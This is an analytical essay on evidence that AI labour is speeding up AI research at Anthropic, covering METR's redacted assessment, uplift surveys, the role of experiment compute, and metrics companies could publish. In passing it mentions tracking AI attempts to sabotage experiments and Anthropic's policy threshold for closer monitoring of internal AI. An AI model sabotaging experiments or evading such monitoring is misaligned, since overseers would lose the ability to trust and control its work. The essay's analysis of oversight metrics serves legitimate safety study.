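### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tested research judgement on a smaller scale. It collected 129 moments from sessions in which its staff worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. At each moment, the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared each proposal with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won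 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when its researchers had gone wrong, so a score above 50% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than they do. If Anthropic had chosen their best decisions instead, Claude would probably have lost most of the comparisons. Anthropic says the comparison is not like-for-like.

The change between models is more informative, since both were tested on the same moments. With 129 cases, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so Claude probably improved, but by an uncertain amount. The judge might also score answers from its own family of models too highly. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment lacked more than good suggestions at single moments. They also had to notice over several days that their whole approach was failing.

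### Why the results differ

Agents do best on tasks where results can be checked quickly and reliably. Automatic scoring doesn't fully explain where they succeed. Epoch's task had numerical scores too, but they were noisy and each attempt required a training run. In the NanoGPT contest, a run takes less than two minutes, so an agent can repeat it many times to find out whether a small gain is real. For a research paper, no quick test can show whether the question was well chosen or the conclusion follows.

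Being able to check results quickly also makes unreliable agents useful. In *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent based on GPT-5 beat the existing method in only 1 of 15 runs, but that run also beat the human researchers' solution. If every run had an independent 1-in-15 chance of success, 45 runs would produce at least one success about 95% of the time. A company could justify paying for all 45 if a computer could identify the successes, but probably not if an expert had to spend days judging each result.

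This matters for research on the largest models. METR notes that a new pretraining method may need millions of dollars of computing power before its value is clear. Companies use small experiments as a substitute, but these can be misleading, as the agents' 97% result partly was.

Agents' success was similarly uneven in OpenAI's data from real work. From March to October 2026, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that take four to eight. In October they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on the same data, adds that they succeeded at 29% of tasks that involved building environments for training and testing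 models.

Ease of checking only partly explains the agents' success rates. Agents succeeded at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models, although METR expects improvements in that area to be easy to check. Large production systems may be harder to change than a short contest program. OpenAI warns that staff change which tasks they give to agents as the models improve, so the success rates don't measure performance on a fixed set of tasks.

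Anthropic reports a much higher figure, a 76% success rate in May 2026 on the most open-ended tasks its staff gave Claude Code. But one of its examples of such a task is finding the setting that made thousands of training jobs crash. Although the problem had no clear specification, anyone could tell when the crashes stopped, which makes it very different from deciding which research question deserves six days of work.

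### Why a spurt can be temporary

Agents that are good only at easily checked improvements could still speed up AI progress considerably for a while. METR's classification of the NanoGPT records suggests how much such improvements can contribute. Ideas it rated shallow or moderate made training about 21 times as fast, out of a total speedup of 31 times, which is 89% of the progress on a logarithmic scale. Anthropic similarly argues that, in AI as a whole, big new ideas arrive years apart and most progress in between is incremental.

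In the same contest, the easy gains ran out. Most early records applied techniques that researchers elsewhere had already developed, and each 1% improvement cost about $200 of human labour. These shallow ideas were valuable partly because others had done the deeper work. Later contributors increasingly had to invent their own techniques, and the cost of each 1% improvement rose to about $2,500.

Suppose that half of a company's algorithmic progress, measured in logarithms, comes from tuning that agents can do, and half from new ideas that only people can supply. People have left a backlog of tuning that would take them 18 months to clear, and new ideas add to it as fast as people used to work through it. Agents that tune four times as fast would clear the backlog in six months, during which algorithms would improve 2.5 times as fast. If algorithms account for 54% of AI progress, overall progress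 would be about 1.8 times as fast. Once the backlog was gone, agents could tune only as fast as people supplied new ideas, so the pace would return to normal, though the company would keep its nine-month lead in algorithms.

The numbers are invented, but they show that an acceleration as large as the one METR measured at Anthropic could come from AI labour and still not last. Cunningham and colleagues allow for such temporary accelerations because the strength of a feedback loop can change. AI might improve rapidly at some kinds of optimisation but not at every kind that AI research needs. The loop could then sustain itself for a time and weaken when the remaining work became the bottleneck.

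Different parts of training can also speed up by different amounts. Pretraining loss is a natural target for agents because it is a single number a computer can calculate, but OpenAI's agents usually fail at building good environments for reinforcement learning. In 2026, improvement in OpenAI's pretraining loss sped up far more than improvement in its capability scores. A speedup in one part of training would produce this pattern, but human discoveries and extra computing power could also produce it.

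A spurt of progress would last longer if agents also learned to come up with the ideas. Their judgement may be improving, since results on Anthropic's test rose from 51% to 64%, but no test has yet shown that they can reliably find the kind of new methods that would replace the ideas already used.

### How agents can fail alone and still help

Most tests of autonomous research give an agent little or no credit for work that would have been useful to a person. Suppose a project takes a researcher ten weeks, with eight spent on engineering and two on choosing experiments and interpreting results. An agent that does the engineering in one week cuts the project to three weeks. But if the same agent worked alone and chose the wrong experiments, it would fail every time. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had roughly these strengths and weaknesses, so a researcher who redirected them on the first day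 might have got good work out of them. METR also notes that its expenditure horizon measures only what agents achieve without people, and that people and agents together could do better than either alone.

In OpenAI's best-known example, GPT-5.6 Sol did valuable work by carrying out a procedure, without producing a new algorithm. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol needed only a brief prompt to find suitable training configurations, choose chips and run the training script for a smaller model. OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks.

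OpenAI's staff also say the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came mostly from people. Researchers in post-training and safety said people came up with all the main ideas and models helped carry them out. Some pretraining specialists had developed solutions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said it had suggested important ideas.

These researchers nevertheless value the agents highly. OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Accepting six people with agents in place of ten without them implies an uplift of about 1.7-fold. Giving up 30% of computing power implies an uplift of about 1.9-fold, assuming a labour elasticity of 0.35. The answers are guesses about an untested situation, but the two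 implied uplifts are close to each other and to the gains in value that technical workers reported to METR.

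## The outside assessment of Anthropic's internal data

Until late 2026, outsiders had to judge Anthropic's acceleration from released models, estimated budgets and figures the company published. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR examined internal data and interviewed staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI now accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic let METR publish its main measurement of the pace but removed most of the reasoning about the cause.

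### What METR saw and what it could publish

The public document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is a redacted version of a report of about 100 pages. thezvi quotes METR's summary of the data it received:

- benchmark and AECI scores for internal models, with sample tasks;
- the compute used in different kinds of training;
- past gains in algorithmic efficiency, and in how well Anthropic used its chips and data;
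- staff numbers, and which people were responsible for which advances;
- code output, surveys of uplift by team, and spending on running AI agents.

METR also interviewed about 15 key staff on a wide range of subjects, but not the most sensitive ones. Anthropic refused a few requests for data, and The Indian Express quotes METR as calling its flow of information "relatively narrow". The two Anthropic researchers who worked most closely with METR also collected data and did some of the analysis, so METR partly depended on the company it was assessing. METR took no payment. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, it is funded by donations, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

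The most valuable data concerned three models that the public has never seen. Anthropic finished training the first in July, the second in August or September, and the third in September or October. Their data let METR follow the trend almost up to the day it finished its work.

In return for access, METR let Anthropic delete any non-public information from the report. METR kept the right to state its broad conclusions and to disclose whether they depended on deleted material. Anthropic then deleted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. The company said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other AI developers.

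METR could publish its conclusions freely, so the deletions probably did not change them, but readers have to take much of the argument on trust. METR says that much of the evidence had several plausible explanations, and that even its own team, who had seen it, disagreed about how to interpret it. Most of the staff on the project, but not all, supported the estimate of a doubling.

### How much faster?

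Since October 2025, Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR, which also considered the redacted evidence, judges overall that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the confidence interval because it also allows for the chance that the index measures capability poorly.

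METR had reason to expect a smaller number. Improvements get harder to find, and much of AI progress comes from training compute. Unless training compute grows faster, a large acceleration therefore requires some other input to grow very quickly.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Most of the analyses gave a result near 2, according to Rodriguez in the podcast episode *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. But the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies.

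METR offers two explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or rivals may have tuned their models more closely to the tests, so that comparisons with them understate Anthropic's progress. The first explanation is related to METR's warning that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow.

Public scores give a rough idea of how much a slow start could have raised Anthropic's measured acceleration. On Epoch AI's index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.9 in November 2025, a gain of about 14 points a year. The best score from any company rose by 15.5 points a year after the 2024 break. If Anthropic had matched that rate, its later acceleration would have been about 1.7-fold instead of 1.9-fold. The calculation mixes two versions of the index, but it suggests that a slow start explains only part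 of the result.

Rodriguez reports that the philosopher Toby Ord argued that Claude Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run, which would have raised scores once without changing the later trend. Allowing for that jump, Ord also found that progress was only 1.4 times as fast. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic had redacted.

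That reply is fair, though nobody outside Anthropic can test it. The published figures also give some evidence against Ord's explanation. If Mythos Preview had been a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, adding later models should have lowered the estimated acceleration. Instead, adding the newest unreleased models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to cast doubt on METR's result with public data and, according to Rodriguez, ended up convinced. Some acceleration therefore looks fairly secure. Whether it is closer to 1.4-fold or 2-fold matters a great deal for identifying the cause, because the uplift needed to explain it rises steeply. If AI labour caused all of the acceleration, a 1.4-fold pace would require an uplift of about 3- to 5-fold, with a labour elasticity between 0.55 and 0.35, while a doubling would require 7- to 20-fold.

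The AECI also mainly measures tasks with answers that a computer or a language model can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, Chan and Huamani report METR's concern that progress on messier tasks may not have sped up as much, which is a serious reservation about the whole result.

The index can also understate progress. METR found that mathematics scores were not rising much faster than before, even though AI was solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. It also saw signs that some growth rates had recently increased further. If so, an average over the whole year would understate the pace in October.

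### How METR got from the pace to the cause

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This is the strongest part of its argument, because METR had Anthropic's own figures and did not have to guess each model's size from its price.

Other possible causes are a burst of hiring, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough. Rodriguez says these may have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it has lasted. The argument is convincing for a single event whose effect would fade, such as one hiring spree.

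The argument is less convincing for inputs that keep growing faster than before. If Anthropic raised its data budget by a larger percentage every quarter, the faster pace could continue without any help from AI. METR had the company's staff numbers, so it could check hiring directly. The summary of METR's data mentions Anthropic's data efficiency but not its data spending, so the public version does not show that METR ruled out such a rise.

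Some of METR's published evidence that AI caused the speed-up comes from Anthropic staff. Several researchers said AI had greatly sped up work in their area, and one told METR that "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Others saw early signs of Claude making research contributions on its own in several parts of training, but most of AI's contribution still came through people working with it.

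The timing is also partly consistent with AI being the cause. The acceleration seems to begin in October 2025, by which time Claude could write code for hours at a time. But Anthropic's code output that quarter implied only a modest uplift, too small to explain a near-doubling. METR likewise thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's contribution grew afterwards.

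The 80% therefore describes the acceleration in October 2026, not the whole year. If the pace had doubled, AI would account for 80% of the increase, and without AI Anthropic would still have progressed 1.2 times as fast as before. METR calls the figure very uncertain. Cotra notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing that AI is the main cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

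### Did the chips for experiments cause part of it?

METR's confident statement covers only training compute, and METR does not say in public that it ruled out faster growth in experiment compute. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses this omission as grounds for dividing the credit for the acceleration differently.

Tadepalli uses a Cobb–Douglas model with an elasticity of 0.55 for research labour and 0.45 for research compute. Suppose that AI makes researchers K times as productive. They then have more ideas worth testing, which makes each chip used for experiments more valuable. If the price of chips doesn't rise, the company gets the most for its money by increasing its research compute K-fold too. Measured in logarithms, labour then supplies 55% of the joint gain and compute 45%. Dividing METR's 80% in these proportions attributes 44% of the acceleration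 to AI labour and 36% to research compute, with the remaining 20% coming from neither.

The split depends on how easily a company can get more chips. Anthropic has to buy or rent them, or take them from training and paying customers. If each doubling of research compute made the next chip 2.5 times as expensive, the company would add far fewer chips, and AI labour would supply about 80% of the joint gain. Chip rents rose by only about 30% in early 2026, but the cost of using a chip for research also includes the revenue it would have earned from customers, which could have risen faster.

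Spending records provide another check. Thomas Kwa estimates that uplift was 2.5-fold in mid-2026. If so, under Tadepalli's rule, research compute should have risen to 2.5 times its previous trend. Between the first and third quarters of 2026, Anthropic's total spending on compute rose to about 1.6 times its trend, and part of that money went to higher rents. If research compute also rose to 1.6 times its trend, AI labour supplied about 70% of the joint gain and compute 30%. Anthropic may have moved chips from other uses to research, which would bring the split closer to Tadepalli's.

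Both authors could also be right, because they may be counting different things. Tadepalli suggests that METR credited AI with the benefit of research chips that Anthropic bought only because AI had made them more useful. Anthropic would have had little reason to buy those chips without the better tools and could not have bought them without the money, so the benefit can be attributed to either AI or investment.

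METR saw no significant shortage of experiment compute, training compute, data or algorithmic ideas that would stop further progress in the following 12 months. Experiment compute may still have been important, because a company that can keep adding chips will not run into a shortage of them. Tadepalli points to a researcher in METR's interviews who no longer felt held back by coding, only by ideas and compute. METR has little confidence in its finding about bottlenecks, because its view changed several times as it received more detailed information.

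More experiment compute would also reduce the AI help needed to explain a doubling. As in the earlier calculation, the table assumes that algorithms must improve 2.85 times as fast to double the pace of all AI progress.

| Experiment compute, relative to its previous trend | Uplift needed, labour elasticity 0.35 | Uplift needed, labour elasticity 0.5 | Uplift needed, labour elasticity 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
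| Unchanged | 20× | 8× | 7× |
| 1.6 times as high | 8× | 5× | 5× |
| Raised by the same multiple as uplift | 2.9× | 2.9× | 2.9× |

The modest estimates from code output are almost enough to explain a doubling if Anthropic raised its research compute in line with uplift. Otherwise, AI must have been helping researchers far more than estimated. Anthropic could show which is closer to the truth by publishing its experiment compute for each quarter.

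### The poll that gave a 12-fold uplift

Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported in October that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double the figure staff had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because they came from informal Slack polls that people had put little effort into answering. A gain for one person also doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

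Cotra nevertheless compares the poll with the uplift needed to double the pace of progress. Giving labour and experiment compute equal weight, Cotra estimates the required uplift at 4- to 9-fold at the start of the acceleration. Uplift would then have to keep growing to sustain the doubled pace, and Cotra guesses that the required level had reached about 10-fold by October.

The match between 10 and 12 is less impressive than it looks, because the necessary uplift could be anywhere from about 3 to 20, depending on the labour elasticity and on how quickly experiment compute grew. Many different poll results would therefore have fitted. The two figures may also measure different things. Cotra's calculation requires everyone at Anthropic to do all their work ten times as fast, whereas someone answering a Slack poll may be thinking only of the time saved on recent tasks.

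Developers in METR's 2025 trial overestimated their speed by a factor of 1.5. If Anthropic's staff did the same, the true uplift was about 8-fold, though the trial is only a rough guide. That uplift alone would double the pace of progress if the labour elasticity is 0.5, but raise it only 1.6-fold if the elasticity is 0.35.

Even a true 12-fold uplift in the autumn would not explain the whole year's speed-up. If that uplift already applied from July to September 2026, and the estimates based on code output are right for the previous three quarters, AI labour would have made progress 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast on average over the year. This range leaves out help with work other than coding in the first three quarters, which would raise it, and the growing difficulty of finding improvements, which would lower it. Since the AECI rose 1.9 times as fast, the calculation supports METR's view that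 other causes mattered early on. It also shows how AI could have become the main cause by October, if the poll was even roughly right.

After the earlier fourfold result, Redwood Research had suggested that a third party survey Anthropic's staff, or that the company's leaders state their own estimates precisely. METR's interviews partly met this suggestion. A careful survey that asked the same people the same question every few months would be much better evidence than separate polls that gave 4, 6 and then 12.

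### How Anthropic's own estimates changed

In April 2026 Anthropic said that the jump to Claude Mythos Preview came mainly from human research and that AI had sped up progress less than twofold. It repeated this limit in its August risk report, writing that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". According to Rodriguez, METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. Anthropic's statement was literally true, but few readers would have guessed that the figure was so close to the limit. KSL reports that METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

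According to thezvi, the technical report on Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's assessment, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold, and the Claude Haiku 5.5 report estimated about 1.7-fold. Infobae explains that METR's figure of 1.9 is higher than the Haiku figure because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The rise from 1.7 to 1.9 therefore comes from the added data and does not mean that progress sped up by that amount between the two reports.

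Whether the number is above or below 2 matters to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, at which it plans to have better protection against theft of its models and closer monitoring of AI within the company. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

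Because of these conditions, the uncertainties in METR's assessment matter for policy. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before October 2025, its rate in that period was not its fastest sustained rate, and doubling it would not be enough. Faster growth in research compute could complicate the second condition, although AI would probably remain a plausible cause even with Tadepalli's split.

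In a separate document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR had objected in its review of the February risk report (METR, 2026) that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it. The later figures support that objection, since people still directed most of Anthropic's research when METR found progress twice as fast.

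In the documents for its share sale, Anthropic first said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Within weeks, it said in a later filing, according to Rodriguez, that it had crossed the threshold, based on both the current pace and what it expected from its next models. It was still evaluating what this meant for its safety measures. The filing is important evidence that the company accepts AI as a plausible cause of a doubling, though its policy does not require it to calculate how much AI contributed.

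### Anthropic's reply and the lack of comparable data

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder who leads much of its safety work, replied to METR on the day the assessment came out. The full reply appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but by an amount that was hard to determine. That is more cautious than METR's 80%. McCandlish also stressed METR's finding that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

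McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. Anthropic defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is plausible, since a description of what had sped up Anthropic's research would be useful to any rival. But it explains hiding particular methods better than hiding totals, such as the growth of the company's research compute.

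McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks of how fast it was progressing and where it stood against its safety policy. The share filing has since resolved the policy question. In a December essay, Kaplan credited algorithms with most of the growth in capabilities, but that does not settle how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, and METR described the access it received as unprecedented. There is much less evidence about other companies. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that, shortly before the announcement of Mythos Preview, AI had sped up research engineering about 1.6-fold at both OpenAI and Anthropic. If that estimate was right, and if AI was the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration, OpenAI should have sped up too.

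OpenAI's published data are mixed, because improvement in its pretraining loss sped up far more in 2026 than improvement in its capability scores. Its staff began to use agents heavily only around the middle of the year, so a larger effect might not have reached its models yet. To find out whether similar AI tools had produced a similar acceleration at OpenAI, METR would need the same access to the company's unreleased models, experiment compute and staff.

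## Measurements that could tell the explanations apart

Because Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence that METR had seen, other researchers still can't tell how much of the acceleration came from AI labour and how much from additional computing power for research. Regularly publishing a few totals would narrow the dispute considerably. The main difficulty is that more money and better AI often change a measurement in the same direction.

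### What each explanation predicts

| Indicator | If AI labour caused the speed-up | If investment caused it | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency at fixed training compute | Rises faster | Rises faster if the money went on experiments, staff or data, but not if it went on larger training runs | Human discoveries |
| Progress per researcher | Rises | Also rises, if each researcher gets more chips | Changes in who counts as a researcher |
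| Progress per unit of experiment compute | Rises | Falls | Human discoveries |
| Share of research spending that goes to running AI | Rises before progress speeds up | Stays low | Wasteful use of agents |
| Gap between companies with and without the strongest internal models | Widens, even between companies with similar budgets | Follows the gap in budgets | Followers copy leaders |
| Progress on tasks that are hard to score | Speeds up later than progress on easily checked tasks | Speeds up at about the same time, if the money buys larger training runs | Reinforcement learning favours easily checked tasks |
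| Chip rental prices | Rise as chips become more useful for research | Rise as budgets grow | Customer demand |

Progress per unit of experiment compute best distinguishes the explanations. Suppose again that research effort has an elasticity of 0.35 with respect to labour and 0.65 with respect to experiment compute. If a company doubles its experiment compute and changes nothing else, its algorithms improve 1.57 times as fast. Progress per researcher rises by 57%, but progress per unit of experiment compute falls by 22%. If AI instead makes the researchers four times as productive, algorithms improve 1.62 times as fast, and both ratios rise by 62%. Progress per researcher is easier for outsiders to estimate, but it rises by about the same amount in both cases.

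A good human idea would also raise both ratios. Several quarters of data would help distinguish the two causes, because discoveries come irregularly, while help from AI should grow as the models improve. The company would also have to report the chips that run its agents. Otherwise, moving chips from experiments to agents would make the experiments look more productive than they were.

Both ratios need a measure of algorithmic progress that doesn't rely on guesses about training compute. A company could get one by training a model every quarter with the newest methods and the same number of operations. Any improvement in the scores would then come from better algorithms or data. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar metric, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given score. Chan and colleagues think companies could estimate it roughly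 from existing models, but accurate figures might require training models that companies would never release. Cunningham and colleagues ask for estimates at several scales, which would show whether a new method helps at every scale or only in large training runs.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues that companies should compare their models on a simpler measure, the pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. On OpenAI's main test set, this loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and it is now below 0.8. thezvi objects that the loss covers only pretraining, and that it is hard to compare across companies because it depends on the training data and on how a model splits text into tokens. A larger training run also lowers the loss, as better algorithms do, so companies would have to publish the compute for each model too to separate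 the two effects.

The share of research spending that goes to running AI indicates how much AI labour a company buys. Like other budget shares, it also approximates how strongly output responds to the input being bought (the elasticity), which here means how strongly research effort responds to AI labour. At a share of 2%, doubling AI labour adds about 1.4% to research effort. At 20%, it adds about 15%. The share would overstate this response if staff ran agents carelessly because the company paid for them. It can also rise because a company has bought more chips for its agents, so a high share shows that AI labour matters but not why there is so much of it.

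To test whether stronger internal models give a company an advantage, researchers would have to compare companies with similar amounts of compute. That is hard because a company with stronger models usually also has more revenue and more chips. Rivals can also learn from the company's released models, which narrows the gap even if AI has sped up the company's research.

Progress on tasks that are hard to score is weaker evidence about what is causing an acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. A feedback loop requires only the narrow kind, so AI could be speeding up research while progress on messier work stayed the same. Companies also apply reinforcement learning mostly where a computer can check the answers, which produces the same pattern even if AI does none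 of the research. Progress on hard-to-score tasks is more useful for judging how many kinds of work an acceleration reaches.

Outsiders can track chip rental prices without help from any AI company, but they can't tell from prices alone why people are paying more. The rise of about 30% in early 2026 could have come from companies running more research agents, customers using more AI or slow deliveries of new chips. Rental prices are still useful for converting spending into computing power. If a company triples its spending on rented chips while prices rise by 30%, it gets only about 2.3 times as much computing power.

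### What companies could publish

Chan and colleagues describe 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has automated research and whether people can still oversee it. The metrics draw on experiments, staff surveys, day-to-day operations and company accounts. Several of them, such as a count of AI attempts to sabotage experiments, concern oversight and so have little bearing on what made progress faster.

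The most relevant measurement is how a company divides its compute among training, experiments, evaluation, internal use of AI and serving customers. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing internal use with customer use. If both grow at the same rate, the company may just be getting bigger, but if internal use grows much faster, AI is probably taking on more of the research. Companies already track their compute closely for planning, so the main work would be sorting it into categories. They would be reluctant to publish the results because rivals could see how much compute they have and how well they use it.

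Another metric is the *capital share*, the percentage of research spending that goes on compute rather than salaries and other costs. Chan and colleagues consider it easy to calculate. But it rises whether a company buys chips for experiments or for AI agents, so it can't separate the two explanations on its own.

The number of researchers is also ambiguous evidence. A company that had automated much of its research might need fewer people, but until automation is complete, AI can make each researcher more valuable and give the company a reason to hire more. Chan and colleagues also suggest using software to record how researchers spend their time. A shift from writing code to directing and checking AI would be good evidence that AI had changed the work, though not that research had sped up.

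Most of these metrics detect automation only after it has happened, and they may not rise in proportion to progress. Under Amdahl's law, automating the last essential task could greatly speed up research while barely changing the metrics.

Cunningham and colleagues start from their equations and ask for the numbers needed to fill them in:

| Data they ask for | Problem with current data | What it would help to estimate |
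|---|---|---|
| Training compute of models since 2024, including reinforcement learning | Outsiders have to guess it | Growth in algorithmic efficiency |
| Research staff by role and seniority | Public counts include people who do no research | Growth in human labour |
| Experiment compute by research area, over time | Estimates cover few companies and years | How far a lack of chips limits research |
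| Inference compute for research, over time | Almost no public data | Growth in AI labour |
| Total research spending, adjusted for prices | No existing price index suits AI research | Growth in research effort |
| Spending on data | Very few estimates | How much progress companies bought from data suppliers |
| Share of technical advances produced by AI | No agreed measure | AI's direct contribution |

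The spending shares matter because they show how much weight each input should get. Cunningham and colleagues calculate growth in research effort as

g_R = S_L g_L + S_E g_E + S_K g_K

Here g_R is the logarithmic growth rate of research effort. L is human labour, E is experiment compute and K is inference compute used for research. Each S is an input's share of research spending, and each g on the right is that input's growth rate.

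Suppose a company's research budget, averaged over a year, is 30% staff, 60% compute for experiments and 10% compute for running AI (inference). If staff grow 1.7-fold, experiment compute 3-fold and inference compute 20-fold, research effort grows about 3.1-fold. If inference compute had grown only 3-fold, research effort would have grown about 2.5-fold. The 20-fold increase makes a modest difference because inference is only a tenth of the budget.

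This formula counts the chips that run AI, not how much work the models get out of each chip. If algorithmic efficiency began improving much faster than these purchased inputs can explain, better models are a plausible cause, but so are human discoveries. If the inputs do explain the speed-up, then it required investment, even if the company bought the chips because its models had become more useful.

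### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies measure how much of their AI research AI performs, how well they oversee their agents and how they allocate compute. To measure the first, Anthropic created the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. Mint reports that Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages, and rated the work on Epoch AI's scale from AL0 to AL5.

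Claude "led" 26% of research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" refers to work at AL4, where Claude needs only a general instruction and supervision. One level lower, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, so it collaborated on roughly two thirds.

The change is large, but Claude's share of the work does not measure its share of progress. If people used to do 100 equally long tasks and Claude now does 26 of them, the staff can do about 35% more of the remaining work, assuming that supervising Claude takes no time. But if people still do all 100 tasks and Claude leads 35 additional ones that nobody would have bothered with before, Claude also leads 26% of the work (35 of 135 tasks), yet it may have contributed almost nothing.

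Tasks also differ in importance. One new training method can matter more than a thousand routine fixes, but an index of work may give it little weight. The opposite error is also possible, because a crucial idea that a person gets while working closely with Claude doesn't count toward the 26%.

Anthropic's capability index began to rise faster in October 2025, but Claude still led less than 1% of the work four months later. So work that Claude led can't have started the acceleration, though AI could have helped in less independent ways.

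Even a perfect index would not separate AI from investment. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. Those agents need chips, so part of the rise in Claude's share may reflect how many agents Anthropic could afford to run. Anthropic's published compute figures don't help much here because they give the proportion of research compute devoted to safety in one week of July (6%, or 12% for research done by AI), rather than the split between experiments and agents.

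Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for measurements like this index and that using AI to judge AI-generated work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Changes in the index at one company are probably more informative than comparisons between companies, if the raters and the sample of work stay the same.

### Experiments inside a company

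Records can show that AI use and progress rose together, but an experiment could show that one caused the other. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute. The most informative version would also vary the AI tools, with four groups of teams:

- older AI tools and the normal amount of compute;
- newer AI tools and the normal amount of compute;
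- older AI tools and extra compute;
- newer AI tools and extra compute.

The last group would show how large the joint effect of AI and compute is, even if there is no unique way to divide the credit between them.

Comparing current AI with older AI tools would be better than comparing it with no AI. It would match the hypothetical case in which a company keeps its budget but its staff must use the AI of early 2025. It might also reduce the participant refusals that spoiled METR's second trial. Chan and colleagues propose a related comparison between people working alone, people working with AI and AI working alone. The results would depend on the tasks, the people's skills and the rules for working with AI.

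An experiment that withheld new tools from some teams would still underestimate the tools' effect, because those teams would benefit from code and findings that colleagues had produced with the new tools. A short trial would also miss gains from research that takes months to produce results.

A more basic obstacle is the number of teams the trial would need. The table uses standard calculations to show how many teams would give a company an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% level. It assumes the same elasticities as before, and that the output of similar teams typically varies by a factor of two for reasons unrelated to the trial.

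| Change to test | Effect on research output | Teams needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes people 4 times as productive | 1.62× | about 30 |
| Experiment compute doubles | 1.57× | about 40 |
| AI makes people 1.5 times as productive | 1.15× | about 370 |

AI companies are unlikely to have hundreds of comparable research teams. They could instead assign short projects at random, or give teams a new internal model on different dates and compare their progress in the meantime. Such trials could show whether AI's effect is as large as staff believe, but they would probably miss a small effect.

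Cunningham and colleagues suggest replacing human researchers with AI agents to reduce the cost. A company could run hundreds of agents on the same problem, varying the number of agents and the compute available for experiments. This would measure how well agents can make up for a shortage of chips. The result might not apply to human researchers, who may be better at choosing a few informative experiments.

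The cheapest proposal is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would indicate the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily labour can replace experiment compute. The table shows how well-informed managers should answer, assuming that doubling both inputs doubles progress. The last column shows their answers to an additional question about having ten times as many researchers.

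| σ | Twice the researchers | Twice the compute | Ten times the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0× | 1.0× | 1.0× |
| 0.5 | 1.2× | 1.5× | 1.5× |
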